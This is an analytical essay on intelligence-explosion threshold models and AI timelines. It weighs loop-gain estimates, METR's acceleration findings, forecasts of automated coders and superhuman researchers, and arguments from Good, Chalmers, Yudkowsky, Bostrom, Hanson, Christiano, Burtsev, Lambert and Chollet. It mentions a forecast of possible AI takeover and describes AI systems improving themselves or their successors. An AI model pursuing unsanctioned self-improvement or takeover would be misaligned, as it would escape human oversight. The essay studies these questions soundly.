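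The acceleration METR found and Naam's data can both be correct, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at one company, while Naam looked mainly at messier work at another. If the ECI rises quickly but models improve slowly at messy research, each ECI point adds less to research effort, and the loop gain is lower than benchmark progress suggests.

### Forecasts

Most forecasts concern when AI will be able to do certain kinds of research work, which is easier to define than when the loop gain passes 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite one exception, a pilot study from August 2025. METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster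 8%. Little more than a year later, METR's estimate for Anthropic was already about halfway between the old pace and three times that pace.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system good enough that a company with it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The main reason for the change was that the tasks AI could complete were doubling in length about every four months, faster than the forecasters had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task an automated coder must be able to complete with 80% success, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

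By August the group preferred to extrapolate uplift. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) subtract 1 from the coding uplift, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. Uplifts of 1.5, 2 and 3 are therefore one doubling apart, with remainders of 0.5, 1 and 2. With this method they don't have to decide what task length amounts to full automation, but any exaggeration in the reported uplift carries over into the forecast. The method made their forecasts only slightly earlier.

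METR's report changed the forecasts much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%.

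In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028. He thinks some people have overreacted to METR's report after ignoring what the companies had been saying for months. He warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can shift the dates considerably.

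The alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further than Mowshowitz. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicts very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Cotra's naive extrapolation gives a similar timescale, with superintelligence within a year if each gain in capability keeps speeding up researchers. Her conclusion depends on the acceleration compounding, and Davidson considers it unsettled whether it will.

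In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Like the dates for a superhuman researcher, his forecast is about automation, which could arrive while the loop gain is still below 1.

### Data that would narrow the estimate

AI companies could reduce much of this uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they most want to see for each factor in the loop gain.

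| Factor | Useful data |
|---|---|
| Returns to research | Training compute for models since 2024; yearly research spending, divided among staff, experiments and inference |
| Response of research effort to capability | Trials that measure the benefit of a more capable model; share of technical advances that AI produces; results of AI agents on real training problems |
| Response of capability to algorithms | Algorithmic efficiency measured at several training scales |

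Headcount would be more useful if companies counted researchers and engineers separately and gave their seniority. Total spending would help only if it were adjusted with a suitable price index. If a company spends four times as much on research and its inputs become 20% cheaper, its research effort has grown fivefold. No existing index fits AI research, where compute prices have usually fallen and wages haven't, so each company would have to build its own.

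Measuring the second factor requires a new kind of experiment. Most uplift studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, but the loop gain depends on the benefit of a better model over a slightly worse one. A company could randomly assign teams to two models five ECI points apart. With returns to research of 1, the better model would have to raise research effort about 2.2-fold for the loop to be at the threshold. At the 9% per point in the calibration, it would raise effort about 1.5-fold. A trial could plausibly detect that difference if the company could judge the value of the research and not just the amount of work. The company would also have to give the teams realistic limits on experimental compute, since a shortage of experiments could reduce the benefit of better models across the whole company.

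## Why threshold models are disputed

Every estimate of a loop gain assumes that a threshold exists and that a single measure can describe AI capability. Critics question both assumptions. Others accept them but doubt that anyone would notice the gain passing 1, or that it would stay above 1 for long. These four disputes are separate, so someone can believe in the threshold and still expect AI to cross it unnoticed and soon drop back below it.

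### Whether better machines lead to an explosion

Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion does not account for diminishing returns. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second designs one that is 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

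In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the premise that Good's argument needed. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. This means the loop gain is 1, compared with 0.5 in the series above. Chalmers thought denying this thesis was the most promising way to resist the argument. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he called the thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it.

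*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the same question as one about returns on investment and describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each step in performance takes exponentially more work than the last. If improvement grows with the natural logarithm of effort, for example, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement. Adding those to the original effort raises the yield to 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. In a "combustion", the gain is slightly above 1, as Yudkowsky thinks it has been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. In an "explosion", the gain is far above 1, because an AI can use its intelligence to improve its own hardware and algorithms directly.

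Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, and bases this partly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so natural selection apparently did not need exponentially more effort for each gain in intelligence. But he accepts that what is hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers, and vice versa. Evolution is therefore weak evidence about AI research, and estimates of the returns to software research fall on both sides of the threshold.

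In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues for diminishing returns on the grounds that good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks and physical limits slow growth, and even exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance. The best reply to the point about ideas is that threshold models already include it, since the threshold depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than ideas become harder to find. On physical limits, Eth and Davidson point out that software might improve enough to sustain an explosion on a fixed stock of hardware.

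Yudkowsky's more general answer to lists of bottlenecks is that an intelligent agent can look for ways around an obstacle, whereas a pile of uranium cannot push a control rod back out. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that AI may find such ways but adds that using them takes time. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies avoided costly Western methods by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes, but these took years of trials, regulation and adaptation to reshape the industry. A similar delay in AI would lengthen the development cycle without necessarily bringing the loop gain below 1.

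### Bostrom's optimisation power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the effort that goes into improving a system from the difficulty of improving it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his 2014 book, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort put into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of doing so. Bostrom distinguishes three speeds of takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

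The equation alone cannot predict which will happen, because it does not specify how the two quantities change. Suppose, for example, that the AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence. The table shows how long each doubling of intelligence takes, in arbitrary units.

| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
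|---|---|---|---|
| doubles | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| stays the same | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| halves | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Constant recalcitrance is the threshold here. Growth accelerates if recalcitrance falls, or if optimisation power grows faster than intelligence and recalcitrance does not rise enough to offset the difference.

A participant in the reading group found Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance weak. It relies largely on "overhangs", existing hardware or written knowledge that a new AI could suddenly exploit. These can help only once, and AI developers may already have used them up. The case for a fast takeoff must then depend on a very large increase in optimisation power, which is probably what Bostrom intended. AI systems that do research would supply such an increase, but no one can know without experience whether it would outpace the growing difficulty of the work.

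### One project or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts in 2008 whether AI could improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky later described Hanson's position, but cautioned that Hanson had not confirmed the description. In this account, no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the world's progress in computer science. Improvements come from the whole economy, so no project can get far ahead of the rest. Growth could still be very fast, since Hanson had predicted that AI would make the world economy double in between a month and a year.

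Yudkowsky replied by asking why, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders, so poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting what others have discovered. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because improvements in their genes did not spread to other species. Whether one AI project could pull away therefore depends on how easily others can copy its improvements. Yudkowsky expected a single leader, but the rapid progress of open-source chess programs made him take Hanson's alternative more seriously.

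Spreading improvement across many organisations does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration. In Burtsev's model, linked laboratories can be supercritical together even if none is supercritical alone. Weak links are enough if there are many of them. Suppose ten laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.5, and each gains another 0.06 from each of the other nine. The total is 0.5 + 9 × 0.06 = 1.04, just above the threshold of 1, although each laboratory alone is well below it. If more secrecy cut each transfer to 0.05, the total would fall to 0.95.

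Burtsev also simulated three arrangements of laboratories or national blocs. For each arrangement, the table shows how many years pass before the first laboratory or bloc reaches broad competence, and how many more before one reaches a level far beyond that.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay before an improvement feeds back | Years to broad competence | Further years to the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
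| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open sharing | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The laboratories that share openly put in the least effort but make the second step fastest. All the parameters are illustrative, and several differ between the scenarios, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sharing. It does suggest that Hanson's view is compatible with a threshold. Hanson could be right that no single project takes off by itself, even if the research community as a whole accelerates.

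### Whether anyone would notice

Paul Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Developers will already be using the mediocre version because even modest help is valuable, so progress should speed up gradually rather than jump when one project reaches a critical level. He expected the world economy to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

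A gradual rise in the loop gain is compatible with a threshold. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor. Each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod out a little further, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Once *k* reached 1.0006, the level kept doubling every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and without them *k* would have been only 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

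The length of the development cycle makes a similar difference in AI. The next table uses Burtsev's equation with a six-month cycle. As in earlier examples, algorithmic efficiency triples each year at the starting pace, and β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, is 0.5.

| Reproduction number | Time for the effect of an extra improvement to double |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 32 years |
| 1.1 | 16 years |
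| 1.5 | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 1.9 years |

A loop only 5% above the threshold would be practically impossible to recognise from a few years of data. AI researchers also have no calculation comparable to the one Fermi used to predict when his nuclear pile would become critical. He understood neutrons well enough to work out that this would happen between the 56th and 57th layers.

Christiano's argument is less reassuring if the gain rises quickly. People would have time to recognise what is happening if a loop's gain took ten years to rise from 1 to 1.5, but not if it took six months, even if the rise was smooth.

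His economic warning sign might also come too late, because AI could speed up work inside laboratories well before it doubled world output. The best reply is that developers have strong commercial reasons to sell useful systems early, as the rapid growth of AI revenue suggests. But companies can also keep their best models for internal use, and most executives surveyed so far report no effect of AI on their firms' productivity.

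Yudkowsky and Burtsev also disagree about where to look for the threshold. Yudkowsky's best guess is a level of ability somewhere between an improved program-optimising tool and a fast, parallel version of the mathematician John von Neumann. Burtsev argues that the threshold need not fall at a particular level of ability, because it also depends on how well an organisation turns AI's contributions into better systems. If he is right, even a perfect test of a model's intelligence could fail to show when the threshold is crossed.

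### How long a supercritical period could last

A loop that passes the threshold can fall back below it. In Burtsev's main scenarios, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research paradigm, with broad competence at 0.5 and the higher level at 0.8. As capability rises, a growing share of AI's contributions makes it through testing and training into the next system, which strengthens the loop. But improvements also become harder to find as the limit approaches, which eventually weakens the loop.

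The times below are Burtsev's, and the peaks and ranges follow from his formula. He chose illustrative parameters to produce different kinds of behaviour, and most of them have not been measured directly.

| Scenario | Highest reproduction number | Capability range above the threshold | Years to broad competence | Years to the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | none | 24.0 | 96.0 |
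| Weakly supercritical | 1.06 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the weakly supercritical scenario, the feedback loop falls below the threshold of 1 long before AI reaches broad competence, but AI still reaches that level 71 years sooner than it would without feedback. A slightly weaker loop that peaked at 0.99 would follow almost the same path without ever becoming supercritical. The strength of the feedback over the whole period therefore matters more than whether it briefly exceeds 1.

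Burtsev assumes a fixed limit, which guarantees that the supercritical period ends. He acknowledges that a new architecture or theory could move the limit, which would make easier research available again and might start another period of amplification. Whether growth stays above the threshold then depends on how often such breakthroughs happen and whether AI can produce them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that current systems are probably much better at exploiting an existing paradigm than at creating a new one. It predicts breakthroughs in the coming decade, but initially from people working with increasingly capable agents.

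### How large and fast an acceleration might be

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what happens after full automation. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each researcher at an AI company. Each system is as capable as the researcher but thinks 30 times as fast, so the amount of thinking devoted to research rises 900-fold. The company's compute stays constant, and nobody slows the work down for safety or legal reasons.

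The results depend mainly on three uncertain quantities. Davidson and Houlden assume that automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They put returns to research between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and assume that software can become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reaches its limits. The simulations draw values from these ranges many times and record how much progress follows.

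| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it happens within a year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

"Progress" here includes the usual gains from additional compute. Software has provided about half of recent progress, so making three years' worth of progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

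In the model, returns to research fall by a fixed amount with each doubling of efficiency and reach zero at the limit. For example, suppose returns start at 1.2 and the limit is 10¹⁰ times the starting efficiency. Returns then fall below 1 after five or six doublings, when software is about 46 times as efficient. By then the pace has risen at most about 50% above the initial eightfold pace, so the jump from automation speeds up progress far more than the acceleration afterwards. Progress then slows, but it does not fall below the initial eightfold pace until software is about 2,000 times as efficient as at the start. In this example, most of the very fast progress happens after returns have fallen below the threshold of 1.

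Forethought's forecast is more moderate than some earlier ones. Bostrom thought AI could plausibly go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, and Yudkowsky allowed for anything from seconds to years. But Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would make algorithms more than ten times as efficient.

The distance to the limits is the weakest part of the calculation. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, but they largely guess how much more efficient it could become after that. They also assume that labour can partly make up for a shortage of experimental compute, which existing data can't confirm or rule out. The forecast could also be too low, because the simulation adds no new chips and leaves out radically new kinds of AI.

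### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development but expects friction to prevent a fast takeoff. He thinks recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which each model improves its successor by more than the last did, without losing efficiency. But he expects repetition and waste to increase as companies add agents and compute.

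One source of loss is that agents work best when they have a single number to improve, while good researchers have to combine many ideas without damaging a model's other abilities. Lambert thinks gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training. A second source of loss is that similar agents tend to produce similar ideas. A researcher may benefit greatly from three or four agents, but few people could find useful work for 300 or 400 every day. People also decide which projects get expensive compute, so organisational politics will continue to slow research.

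In Burtsev's formula, a loop can be above the threshold even if these losses remove most of AI's potential contribution, as long as that potential is large enough. Lambert's argument holds only if losses grow quickly enough to cancel the benefits of better models. He gives good reasons to expect this if companies only run more copies of the same model, but more capable or more varied models might waste less effort.

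Lambert wrote in March, before METR estimated that the rate of improvement in Anthropic's models had nearly doubled. The estimate doesn't refute his view, because he also predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step and warned that a curve that later flattens can look exponential at first. Continued acceleration after the easier uses of AI in research run out would be much stronger evidence against his view.

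### Whether one number can describe capability

The AI researcher François Chollet objected in a 2017 essay that intelligence is not a quantity a system can simply increase, because a mind's abilities depend on its body, surroundings, tools and culture as well as its brain. He also argued that science already feeds its results back into research, yet its progress has been roughly steady despite an enormous increase in resources.

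However, the loop requires only better AI research, not greater intelligence in every setting. AI could also provide a kind of feedback that science has lacked, because more efficient AI software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. A discovery in physics does not produce more physicists. Chollet's comparison therefore supports the claim that research gets harder, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when researchers are software.

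*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related complaint that Bostrom says too little about what intelligence is. Without a unit of intelligence, the claim that progress is linear or exponential can be ambiguous. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above another can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. If a program gains 400 points each decade, its rating rises linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. The same ambiguity affects Thorstad's point about steady gains in performance and Lambert's prediction that progress will look linear.

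The loop gain avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on the units of capability. But using it still requires assuming that the chosen measure reflects the abilities that matter for AI research. If a model improves at coding but not at choosing research directions, a single score can rise without a matching increase in research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capability matters here because, for algorithms to keep accelerating, only the narrow abilities used to improve them have to feed back. Many of these abilities, such as coding, are easier to check and practise than most other work.

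In the invented example below, algorithmic efficiency grows at an increasing rate, but each further gain raises broad capability by less. The elasticity is the percentage increase in broad capability for each 1% increase in efficiency.

| Year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Elasticity of broad capability | Growth in broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 22% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.35 | 18% |
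| 3 | 75% | 0.20 | 12% |

A laboratory that measured only its training code would see a clear acceleration over these three years, while a business using its models for other work would see progress slow. The same distinction matters for Thorstad's definition of the singularity hypothesis, which requires both accelerating growth in general intelligence and a resulting discontinuity in human history. An acceleration confined to algorithms and coding would meet neither condition.

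A narrow acceleration might broaden, however. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that keeps learning while people use it. Either could help AI with work for which training data is scarce.
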